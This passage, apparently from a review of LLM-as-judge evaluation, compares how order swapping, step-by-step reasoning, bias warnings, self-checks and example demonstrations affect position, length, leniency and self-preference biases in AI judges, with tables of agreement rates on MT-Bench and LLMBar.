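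Soumik's comparison of nine strategies shows why the treatment of ties matters. None of the strategies is described as adding demonstrations. The next table gives agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and with the correct choice on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has misleading appeal. "Swap" means calling a tie when the two orders disagree, and "combined" adds a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap:

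| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
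| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Swapping helped slightly on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but four of the five judges rarely did so with the plain prompt, so extra ties could raise agreement there. One answer is better in every LLMBar pair, so every tie is an error. Extra ties don't explain Claude's gain with the combined method, because Claude called fewer ties with it than with the plain prompt.

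Step-by-step reasoning never lowered agreement on either benchmark. It reduced the preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the preference for padding (see the earlier table). Jayarao and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced bias in their Qwen 3 judges, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it sometimes increased self-preference.

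Reasoning may reduce leniency when the judge can work out the answer. In the 2023 maths test, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only six of 20 when told to solve the problem first. The test didn't measure how often GPT-4 rejected correct answers.

Letting the judge answer "equal", which might seem to prevent arbitrary choices, can increase disagreement between the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added that option to an ordinary comparison prompt, disagreement rose in six of eight cases. DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70%, although it used the option for only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first.

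The "equal" option worked better when the judge graded each quality separately and analysed the summaries before choosing. Together, the analysis and the option reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with separate grading without either. With both, the judge called 51% to 67% of the comparisons equal in both orders and picked a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. Some of those ties may be correct, but the study had no human grades to check them against.

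Disagreement also depended heavily on which quality was being graded. The median rate was 4.0% for fluency, 10.3% for coherence, 15.3% for consistency and 42.7% for informativeness. Limiting both summaries to the same length doesn't determine which one contains the more important facts.

Warning the judge about a bias, or asking it to check its verdict for that bias, can also help. Yin and colleagues tried both, and describe no demonstrations:

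| Judge | Same verdict in both orders: plain | Warned | Self-check | Correct despite length: plain | Warned | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

The self-check's especially strong result against length bias may overstate its effectiveness, because the correct answer in that test was always the short one. A judge that had simply started penalizing long answers would also score well. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming length, its accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%.

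### What demonstrations are known to do to each bias

| Bias | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Position | Reduced in the 2023 test, although GPT-3.5 began to favour the other slot |
| Option label | Apparently not tested separately in judges |
| Length | Apparently not tested separately |
| Self-preference | Apparently not tested separately |
| Leniency | Increased or reduced, depending on the grades shown |

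The evidence on leniency comes from studies of which examples to show in the prompt. The judge tested by Ahmad and colleagues became more lenient when most of the examples were marked as accepted, even though it saw the true answer. In Yoshida's study of essay grading without a reference answer, GPT-3.5 graded more strictly when the last example had a low score.

Demonstrations could plausibly bias the judge towards an option label in the same way. If A wins in three of the four examples, the judge might favour A. *Beyond Performance* (2024) lists the choice and order of examples among the suspected causes of label bias in classification. Zheng and colleagues gave A and B one win each, which avoids this imbalance.

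The closest evidence on self-preference comes from *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which found that judges overrated text to which they assigned a high likelihood and underrated text to which they assigned a low one. Using the most strongly affected cases as examples in the prompt reduced this bias and improved evaluation on two tasks, describing data in words and correcting grammar. The paper suggests that the same bias might explain self-preference, but leaves the question for future work.

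Yang and colleagues argue that prompting, even with examples, can't remove deep-rooted biases, especially in weaker models. The results on predictable wording suggest that carefully chosen examples can at least reduce some of them. To reduce length bias, the examples might include a padded answer with a low grade and a short, complete one with a high grade. A fair test would also need new pairs in which the longer answer is better, because otherwise a judge could do well by learning to prefer short answers.
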